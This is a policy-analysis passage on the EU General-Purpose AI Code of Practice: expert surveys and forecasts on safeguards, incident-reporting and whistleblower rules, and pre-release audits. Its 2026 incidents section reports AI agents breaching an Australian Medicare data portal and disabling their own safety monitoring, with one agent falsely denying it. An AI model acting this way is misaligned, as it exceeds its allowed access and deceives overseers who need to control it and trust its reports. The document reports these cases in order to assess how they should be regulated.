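Uuk and colleagues also report that at least 91% of the experts thought each measure technically feasible, rising to at least 97% for the eight measures the paper recommends. These percentages count every answer except "not feasible". For outside audits, about 2% of the answers were "not feasible", so the paper reports 98%. That 98% includes people who agreed that audits would work, but also people who disagreed, were neutral or did not know.

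The subtraction can be misleading, as it is for unlearning. By this method, 92% of the experts considered unlearning feasible, but only 12 of the 76 agreed that it would reduce harm to democratic processes. An expert who thought unlearning too immature to help could reasonably tick "strongly disagree" or "I don't know", and either answer would count towards the 92%.

The percentages also seem to be averages over the four risks, since the lowest figure above zero is 0.7%, or about half a person. The measures that experts most often marked as infeasible were:

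- know-your-customer checks (9%)
- unlearning techniques (8%)
- sharing safety cases (7%)

Some experts rated customer identity checks "not feasible", which is surprising because banks have done them for decades. Some may have chosen that answer to show that the checks made no sense for a particular risk, such as bias. Others may have been thinking of models whose weights anyone can download, where the provider has no customer to check.

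Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, and their comments expressed more doubt than the percentages suggest. Several questioned whether anyone could forecast a model's specific risks before training it, although only 6% of answers marked pre-development risk assessments as infeasible. Others thought the technical knowledge needed for data curation and advanced researcher access was still developing, although only about 4% and 1% of answers, respectively, marked those measures as infeasible. The percentages almost certainly understate the group's scepticism, but the comments probably overstate it, because experts with doubts may have been more likely to comment.

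## Surveys that asked experts how much mitigation would lower the risk

An agreement rate shows how many experts think a measure works, but not how much they expect it to reduce the risk. In the 76-expert survey, 84% agreed that input and output filtering would effectively reduce CBRN risks. An expert could have agreed whether they expected filters to remove a tenth of that risk or nine tenths. Two other research teams asked for numerical estimates. One asked how much a package of safeguards would lower the chance of a deadly epidemic, and the other asked how likely 24 AI risks were to end in catastrophe with and without extra mitigation.

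### How far safeguards would lower the risk of an epidemic

The epidemic study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which applies forecasting methods to policy questions. LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Williams, Righetti and colleagues recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

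Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. At a constant rate, that would mean one such epidemic about every 330 years.

Participants then gave new estimates, assuming that models had reached certain capabilities by early 2026. One of these capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. On that assumption, the experts' median estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline.

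For the question about safeguards, participants had to imagine something more extreme, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. The package had three parts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

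- a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, so that nobody outside the company can download their weights
- protection of those models against jailbreaks
- a legal duty in major economies for companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and orders

The size of the reduction depends on what it is compared with:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
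|---|---|---|
| How far does the annual risk fall? | 1.25% − 0.4% | 0.85 percentage points |
| What share of the whole risk disappears? | 0.85 ÷ 1.25 | 68% |
| What share of the risk added by AI disappears? | 0.85 ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) | 89% |

An epidemic in this study kills at least 100,000 people, so a fall of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average. This calculation excludes the 1.5% estimate because that estimate is for the scenario about the virology test.

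The median estimate was also slightly lower for the scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza than for the one in which a model passes a written test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the experts found it hard to estimate a probability from a capability.

The calculation also compares group medians, which can move differently from individual estimates. Suppose three experts lower their estimates from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2% and from 5% to 0.1%. The group median falls by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%, but the expert who started in the middle lowered their estimate by only 4%.

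### Why the joint estimate does not rank the safeguards

With the whole package in place, 32% of the risk remains (0.4 ÷ 1.25). If DNA screening and protections on models worked independently, this joint estimate could mean that each leaves about 57% of the risk (0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32), or that one leaves 40% and the other 80% (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32).

The safeguards' effects probably depend on one another. If either of two safeguards would stop most attackers, each could achieve nearly the full reduction alone, and adding the other would gain little. Jailbreak protection, by contrast, works better with closed weights, because an attacker who can download a model can remove its protections. Unless one safeguard undermines another, the joint estimate implies that no single part of the package should lower the risk by more than 0.85 points.

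This limits what the estimate shows about the Code. Providers can make their models harder to jailbreak and keep the weights closed, but they cannot make DNA companies screen orders, so the 89% reduction cannot be credited to AI companies' measures alone. The 27 measures in the 76-expert survey also did not include DNA screening.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Most participants expected models to match the top virologists only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues, working with the research organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This met the condition for the 1.5% estimate, but 1.5% is not necessarily the experts' estimate of the current risk, because people who thought such a model was years away may have assumed that its early arrival would mean rapid progress in everything else too.

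The estimate also assumed that a model with a high test score could help someone do dangerous work in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much such models help novices. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests.

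Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

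The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that they helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. In a pooled analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

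These results are far from the safeguard question's premise that half of non-experts could make influenza with AI. The trial's tasks were also simpler than a real project, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But models have improved since, and a determined attacker might have more time and more skill with AI than the participants. Hong and colleagues advise against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

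Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had 77 people predict them:

| Median prediction of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

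The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose median predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, were furthest from the result. The groups were small and this was a single trial, so the comparison does not prove that generalists forecast better. But it is a reason for caution about the 76-expert survey, whose participants were chosen for their knowledge, without any record of how accurate their past judgements had been.

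Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If AI adds less risk than the experts assumed, safeguards would also lower the risk by less. For example, if AI added only 0.2 percentage points a year and the package still removed 89% of that, the annual risk would fall by about 0.18 points instead of 0.85.

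### The MIT study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study that is part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and explain their answers. Between rounds, they see the others' answers and reasons and can revise their own. This study ran three rounds from September to November 2025.

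The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. It covered 24 categories of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people did not intend). Experts estimated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 respondents.

For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, under each of two scenarios. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no mitigations specific to AI. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the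 risks.

The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe for five risks. The relative reductions are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
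| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% | 58% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, it still put five above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Even then, it put none below 5%. The panel therefore expected mitigation to prevent a large part of the harm, but to leave far more risk than the epidemic forecasters expected with their package.

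Saeri and colleagues also calculated an average severity for each risk by multiplying each severity level, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding the results. Mitigation lowered this average by 0.36 to 0.53 points, with a median of 0.44. An expert could lower the average by 0.44 by moving 44 percentage points of probability down one level, or by moving 11 percentage points from catastrophic to negligible.

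The estimates for misalignment partly fill a gap in the 76-expert survey, which had no category for loss of human control. The panel thought mitigation would reduce the risk from misalignment by about the same proportion as the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. But it is unclear which measures the experts had in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, such as compulsory outside audits or just a few more filters. They did not ask which measures would work, and they propose a separate Delphi study on that question.

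Estimates fell for all 24 risks, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people considered both scenarios and few would say that sensible precautions make things worse. The size of the fall is more informative, although estimates that started high had more room to fall.

The MIT percentages are not comparable with those in the epidemic study. The epidemic study's annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, far below the MIT survey's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. But the MIT category is much broader, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count even if nobody died. The MIT figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the epidemic figures are medians. Selection may also have raised the MIT figures. Only 20% of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered. Saeri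 and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

### What ratings and forecasts can each show

Ratings are quick to give, so each of the 76 experts could judge 27 measures against four risks in one sitting. The results show which measures deserve closer study. Forecasts take much more work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a study in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the steps of an attack. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a reason, and the researchers cut questions to keep the work manageable. Asking about each combination of measures would take even longer, since 27 measures form 351 possible pairs. It is therefore more practical to ask about a package of measures, although the answers don't show how much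 each measure contributes.

A forecast estimates how much a mitigation would lower the risk, which a government can weigh against the mitigation's drawbacks. If DNA screening and protections on models together lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, officials can compare the lives saved with the expense and the loss of open models. They can't make that comparison with an agreement rate of 84%, because it doesn't measure how much the risk would fall.

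People can also check forecasts against what happens, which is hard to do with an answer like "somewhat agree". In the biology forecasts, experts expected models to master the virology test years later than they did, but forecasters also expected AI to help novices much more than it did. These errors partly offset each other in estimates of the overall risk.

The estimates of epidemic risk itself are much harder to check. If the true annual risk were 1.25%, the median estimate without safeguards, a year without an epidemic would have a probability of 98.75%. At 0.4%, the median estimate with safeguards, the probability would be 99.6%. Fifty years without an epidemic would have a probability of 53% at the higher risk and 82% at the lower, so even that record would only modestly favour the lower estimate.

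Experts' own uncertainty is just as wide. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a co-author of both the epidemic study and the laboratory trial, asked six experts and five superforecasters about epidemics started by lone attackers. If AI could help many more science graduates make influenza and plan an attack, the median expert thought the annual risk would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. The typical 90% range was 0.01% to 1% before the rise and 0.08% to 4.3% after it. Righetti notes that people struggle to tell a one-in-a-hundred-year event from a one-in-a-thousand-year event when they have no direct record to learn from. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but urges analysts to express uncertainty in other ways besides probabilities.

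Righetti's survey and the cybersecurity study both examine how risk changes as AI becomes more capable, but neither estimates what safeguards would achieve. The same is true of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026 that compared slow and rapid AI progress. Researchers could learn more about safeguards by forecasting outcomes that they can observe soon. For example, they could repeat the laboratory trial with safety classifiers switched on for one group and off for another, and ask experts beforehand how much difference the classifiers would make.

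## Incident reports and whistleblower protection

Incident reports drew wider agreement than any other measure in the 76-expert survey, and whistleblower protections came third when the experts chose ten measures to combine. Both give regulators information that would otherwise stay inside a company. Whistleblower protections help staff come forward when managers don't disclose what went wrong, which incident reports rely on them to do. During the drafting of the Code, incident reporting kept its own commitment and gained firm deadlines, but whistleblower protection was reduced from a separate commitment to a few examples of a healthy company culture.

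### Why the experts favoured incident reports

In their survey, Uuk and colleagues defined the measure as companies disclosing AI incidents (including near misses), cyber threats and security incidents to "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) gaining access to a power company's controls without changing anything.

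Several experts pointed to aviation, where pilots report close calls as well as accidents. Crashes are rare, so investigators who studied only crashes would learn slowly, and only after people had died. The experts also stressed prompt reporting, clear procedures and incentives to report. A company has a reason to stay quiet about a failure that could lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

One expert warned that regulators could receive more information than they could use. Some thought reports would be less effective against bias and harm to democratic processes, and one expected them to work better for discrete harms than for cumulative effects. Bias, for example, may never produce a single event worth reporting.

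Some experts also commented on who should receive the reports. One expert wanted companies to share them with each other as well as with governments. Another was concerned about national security if a report dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

### How the incident rules changed

| Version of the Code | Near misses | Deadline for the first report | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
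| First draft, November 2024 | Signatories report them | "Without undue delay" | No period set |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Optional, but "encouraged" | "Without undue delay" | 12 months |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Only in reports on a similar serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 36 months |
| Final text, July 2025 | Only in reports on a related serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 5 years |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came closest to the aviation model. It would have required signatories to "identify, document, and report serious incidents and near-misses to the AI Office". The chairs had not yet decided what counted as serious, and asked participants whether to use the AI Act's definition, which concerns AI systems rather than the models inside them.

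In the second draft, which the European Commission published a month later, they adopted that definition unless the AI Office issued other guidance. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
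- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the second draft, signatories were to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, and the examples left out breaches of fundamental rights. That category is the most relevant to discrimination, so the draft would have made the measure even weaker on bias. Some participants objected, and the chairs removed the passage.

The second draft also made near-miss reports optional. The chairs explained that the first draft was inconsistent, because its general commitment covered only serious incidents while the detailed measure below it added near misses. They resolved this by weakening the measure rather than adding near misses to the commitment.

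Deadlines arrived with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants had asked for clearer timelines, and the chairs adapted the ones that Article 73 of the AI Act sets for high-risk AI systems. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has four:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
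|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the signatory learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. A company could delay the deadline by not looking hard for incidents. To counter this, signatories must also check sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, even without proof. Under the third draft, suspicion was not enough for disrupted infrastructure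 or cybersecurity breaches.

Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and anything the company recommends that the authorities do. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

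The final Code still covers near misses, but only as part of a report on an actual serious incident. In that report, a signatory must describe patterns in its monitoring data that probably relate to the incident, such as near misses. If an agent gained access to a power company's controls but changed nothing, this commitment would require the signatory to mention the event only if a related serious incident followed.

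This reduces the risk of overloading an AI Office that has few evaluators, but it gives up much of what experts valued in aviation reporting. Regular summaries of near misses would have been a reasonable compromise. The final text already accepts aggregate data on near misses when a serious incident has occurred.

The Code also requires signatories to inform fewer parties about incidents than the survey's measure does. They do not have to warn other AI companies or publish anything under its incident rules.

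### Incidents that may fall outside the rules

The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) of the AI Act does not list such breaches among its four serious outcomes. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any conflicting interpretation. A provider could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four outcomes, such as serious harm to property. The AI Office could answer that the drafters would hardly have set a deadline for breaches that providers did not have to report. The Code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

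The European Commission's first guidance on serious incidents did not resolve this. The draft, published in September 2025, covered high-risk AI systems but not the separate duty on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). In November, the Commission published a form for reporting incidents with these models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Before filling in the form, a company must still decide whether it has anything to report.

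The Commission addressed one disincentive by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle that the Code also contains. A report can still give investigators a starting point, however. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm act legal, compares the principle with EU data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

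### What companies disclosed in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

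OpenAI has signed the Code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If OpenAI knew by 30 June that its agent was responsible, and the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, the first report would have been due by 5 July. If the incident was still unresolved, updates would have been due by 2 August and 30 August. The AI Office would then have known at least eight weeks before the Australian government did.

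Even so, Australia would have benefited only if the AI Office had passed the warning on. Commitment 9 requires signatories to inform EU authorities, not foreign governments or the owner of a breached system, and it does not mention incidents whose harm falls entirely outside the EU. OpenAI could also have argued that the breach was not serious because its effects were minor. In June, the Commission could not yet fine a company for reporting late.

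ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Because the Code leaves out near misses, it did not require an incident report if nobody suffered serious harm. A regulator would surely want to know that agents can disable their own monitoring.

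Journalists and lawyers found similar gaps in other incidents. In September OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing such events. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines did not cover this kind of event. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents might not be. The answer can vary partly because the definition depends on the harm that followed, not on how far a model acted outside its developer's control.

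At least one serious-incident report is publicly known. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had submitted one even though the AI Act may not have required it. The article appeared on the website of a company that sells AI training courses, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI or the Commission.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an official report on another incident, known as "RubyGems". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

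The Code does not require incident reports to be public, so companies may have filed others that nobody outside the AI Office knows about. The known cases therefore cannot show how often signatories comply. In those cases, OpenAI disclosed a good deal, but often months later and on its own terms. Fischer and Presta (2026) described the general situation similarly at the end of November, writing in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report.

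This is far from the well-enforced legal duty the experts had assumed, but the Commission has begun to move towards it. El Financiero's *Incidentes de OpenAI levantan alertas en la Comisión Europea* reported that the Commission warned providers after the OpenAI incidents. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents.

### What the experts expected of whistleblower protection

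When a company decides not to report an incident, regulators may depend on its staff to tell them about it. In the survey, whistleblower protection meant that companies would not use restrictive non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former staff to criticise them. Companies would also adopt policies that explain how to report a concern, describe how the company protects people who do, and rule out retaliation.

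The experts valued whistleblowers as an early warning system, and several noted that whistleblowers had exposed harmful conduct in other industries. Some thought protecting them would be particularly effective against bias, discrimination and misinformation, where others had expected less from incident reports. The two measures could complement each other here, because an employee who has seen internal test results may know that a model disadvantages one group even if no single decision looks like an incident. Several experts expected whistleblower protection to help less with risks to democratic processes and critical sectors, because the problems there may be harder to identify.

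The main doubt was whether whistleblower protection works in practice. Several experts cited employers outside the AI industry that had retaliated against whistleblowers despite such protections. Others worried about trade secrets and false or abusive reports. One wanted protection to extend to contractors and outside evaluators, and another wanted safe channels so that reports would not spread dangerous information.

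Multiple experts argued that regulation should require whistleblower protections instead of leaving them to company promises. Uuk and colleagues noted that some AI companies had already made such promises. A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise, and employees are most likely to need protection when the company would prefer not to provide it.

### How the separate commitment disappeared

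In the European Commission's first draft, signatories committed to setting up whistleblowing channels and providing "appropriate whistleblowing protections". They would also tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed. The chairs asked participants which parts of the EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) they should highlight. Article 87 of the AI Act applies this directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

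Many participants wanted the main duties spelled out, so the European Commission's second draft listed them. Companies with more than 50 employees would need:

- secure and confidential internal channels for written and spoken reports
- an impartial person or department to acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months
- proper records
- clear information on how to report inside and outside the company
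- protection from all forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and harassment

The draft also proposed indicators of success, such as an anonymous reporting line and records of how quickly the company acted on concerns. This draft was the most detailed version and the closest to what the experts had rated.

The list lasted less than three months. Participants warned that a summary could differ from the directive and leave companies unsure which text to follow. According to the European Commission's published explanation, the chairs moved the list to a proposed recital in the third draft. That left a promise not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and a yearly reminder about the AI Office mailbox. The chairs called the new requirement "modest", but it also covered small providers, to which participants feared the directive would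 not apply.

The final Code has no separate commitment on whistleblowers. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and the European Commission's text gives seven examples of indicators. The sixth is informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and the seventh is not retaliating. Because the examples are joined by "and/or", a signatory could argue that it has a healthy risk culture without meeting all of them. The third draft did not leave room for that argument, though even under the final Code, a company that had just dismissed a whistleblower would find it hard to make.

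In other respects the final wording is stronger. It defines retaliation broadly, naming legal action, bad performance reviews and hostile working conditions as well as dismissal and demotion. The third draft protected workers, but the final text refers to "any person" with information from work done for the signatory, which could include the contractors and outside evaluators one expert had in mind. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, which partly answers the concern about abuse.

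None of the versions deals directly with non-disparagement agreements, although the survey's description listed them first. If a company used such an agreement to sue a former employee for informing the authorities, that would count as retaliation under the final text. It is less clear whether the text protects someone who goes to the press.

### What EU law and the AI Office's channel add

The Whistleblower Directive applies whether or not a provider signs the Code, which reduces the effect of losing the separate commitment. The Directive also creates the legal duty the experts asked for. But under Article 87 of the AI Act, it covers reports of infringements of the Act, while the Code's example covers information about systemic risks.

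Suppose an engineer believes that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, but the company has followed its own procedures. The engineer might argue that the company had failed in its legal duty to assess and mitigate the risk. But from inside one team, it is harder to judge whether the company has failed in that duty than to judge the risk itself, and an engineer who is unsure of legal protection may say nothing. The third draft's commitment would have covered this case more clearly.

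The chapter's chairs recognised that gaps remained. In a statement published with the final text, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they urged the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblower channel. They wanted it to allow anonymous reports and give people the same rights as national channels do, including response times and clear rules on trade secrets.

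The Commission launched such a channel at the end of November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can also follow the progress of their report and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission promises strict confidentiality, but its description of the tool does not mention the reply deadline that the chairs had also wanted.

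Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that protection against retaliation under the directive would not begin until 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, people who used it therefore had to rely mainly on anonymity, other laws or their employer's promises.

Most of the cases OpenAI later published took place during that period, in May and June 2026. An employee who knew about the Medicare breach in June could have told the AI Office anonymously, months before the Australian government found out. But in a small team, a manager may be able to guess from the details of a report who sent it. It is also uncertain how much an EU directive would help someone who works in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and an EU court could not easily reverse a dismissal.

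## Risk assessments and outside audits before release

Testing a model before release can reveal dangerous abilities while the company can still delay the launch or add safeguards. Incident reports and whistleblowers usually alert a regulator later, after something has gone wrong or someone inside a company has become worried. The 76 experts rated three measures for assessing models before release, and Uuk and colleagues recommend all three. The provider's own assessment caused relatively little dispute during the drafting of the Code, because Article 55 of the AI Act already requires it. Outside testing was far more contentious, but the final text requires it, with two exemptions.

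### What each measure would examine

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology, and its staff worry that it could help someone produce a dangerous virus. They give the model 200 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The company has decided to add safeguards if the model answers at least half of the questions correctly. It answers 90 correctly, or 45%, so the company plans to release it without the added safeguards.

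This test is part of the provider's own pre-deployment risk assessment. As the survey described it, the provider would also consider foreseeable misuse, consult specialists in the field, and allow for ways people could make the model more capable after training. The results would then inform the decision whether to release the model.

In an outside audit, an independent body tests the model itself. In this example, the auditors use fine-tuning access to train the model a little further on biology, then ask the same 200 questions. The model now answers 120 correctly, or 60%, well above the company's limit.

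An external assessment of the testing procedure examines how the company ran its test. The reviewers might find that staff gave the model only one attempt at each question and no web search, although real users would have both. They might also object that 200 questions are too few. If the questions are a random sample of all such questions, the 95% margin of error on the company's result is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07

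The model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 52%, so the test does not show that the model is below the limit.

| Measure | Who does the work | What they examine | Finding in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | The company | The model and its likely misuse | 45%, below the limit |
| Outside audit | An independent body | The model | 60% after some fine-tuning |
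| External assessment of testing procedure | An outside evaluation firm | The company's tests | One attempt, no web search, too few questions |

The audit would catch the problem with this model, but the company might repeat the same weak test on the next one. The procedural review would improve later tests too, but reviewers who never tested the model could not say how capable it was.

In practice, evaluators would often do some of both, and the survey did not separate the two measures clearly. Its description of the procedural review includes red-teaming how the company runs its tests, which means deliberately looking for weaknesses in the process. Respondents may have found the two measures hard to tell apart, since their agreement rates differed by at most five percentage points for any risk.

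### Why the experts wanted outsiders, and what worried them

The experts' main argument for outside evaluation was independence. Several thought that a company's own assessors might lean towards release because the company wants to sell the model. Outsiders have less reason to do so, and they may notice problems that the internal team has missed. Both advantages apply even if everyone at the company is honest. Staff who have worked with a model for months may not think to test it differently.

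It was less clear who the outside auditors should be. Several experts thought governments might lack the necessary AI expertise and preferred independent specialists. But multiple experts also doubted the current abilities of evaluation firms, especially for CBRN risks. An audit of the imagined biology model would need expertise in both virology and language models, which few organisations have.

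Money can also compromise an outsider's judgement, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Experts warned of conflicts of interest and of evaluations that become "rubber stamps". One expected a new commercial sector similar to financial auditing, where the audited company usually pays the auditor.

The experts also pointed out that many risks had no standard evaluation method. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and a company could choose the one whose methods suited it. Some experts called for clear criteria to prevent this. One mentioned false negatives, in which a dangerous model passes a test. Another said audits could be burdensome and slow innovation.

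Even a good test before release covers some harms better than others. Several experts considered CBRN risks and disruption of critical sectors easier to test for than effects on democracy, which auditors cannot observe in advance.

The experts' comments on bias conflict. One expert thought audits would be particularly useful for well-defined risks such as bias, but in comments on feasibility, experts doubted that auditors could identify biases effectively. Both views are plausible. An auditor can easily check whether a model rates the same job application differently under different names, but predicting how small differences will add up across thousands of products is much harder. Several experts therefore wanted companies to keep monitoring models after release.

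### How the requirement changed during drafting

Under the first draft of the Code, providers that signed would test their own models at regular points during training, for example each time a model's effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. After release, they would repeat relevant tests at least every six months. They would also use fine-tuning, better prompts and additional software to find out what the model could do at its best.

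The second draft added a "considerable safety margin" for abilities the tests might have missed. The company in the example could hardly have relied on a five-point gap under that rule. The European Commission's third draft kept the commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life, particularly before release.

The rules on outside evaluation changed much more:

| Version of the Code | Outside evaluation before release | When a provider could go without it |
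|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | No specific exemptions |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for risks that met certain conditions | If the conditions did not apply, or a good-faith search found no qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Still required | In fewer cases than under the second draft |
| Final text, July 2025 | Independent external evaluators test the model | If the model is "similarly safe" to a compliant one, or the provider cannot appoint a qualified evaluator |

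Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that this went beyond the AI Act, and asked whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models. The chairs had similar doubts and asked participants who would count as an appropriate evaluator in such a young industry, and when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

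Some participants wanted stricter requirements, while others thought outside assessment should be entirely voluntary. Providers feared that outside assessment would in practice mean that no model could reach the market without an evaluator's approval.

The chairs' compromise in the second draft limited the requirement for outside assessors to two situations. A signatory needed them for a risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk.

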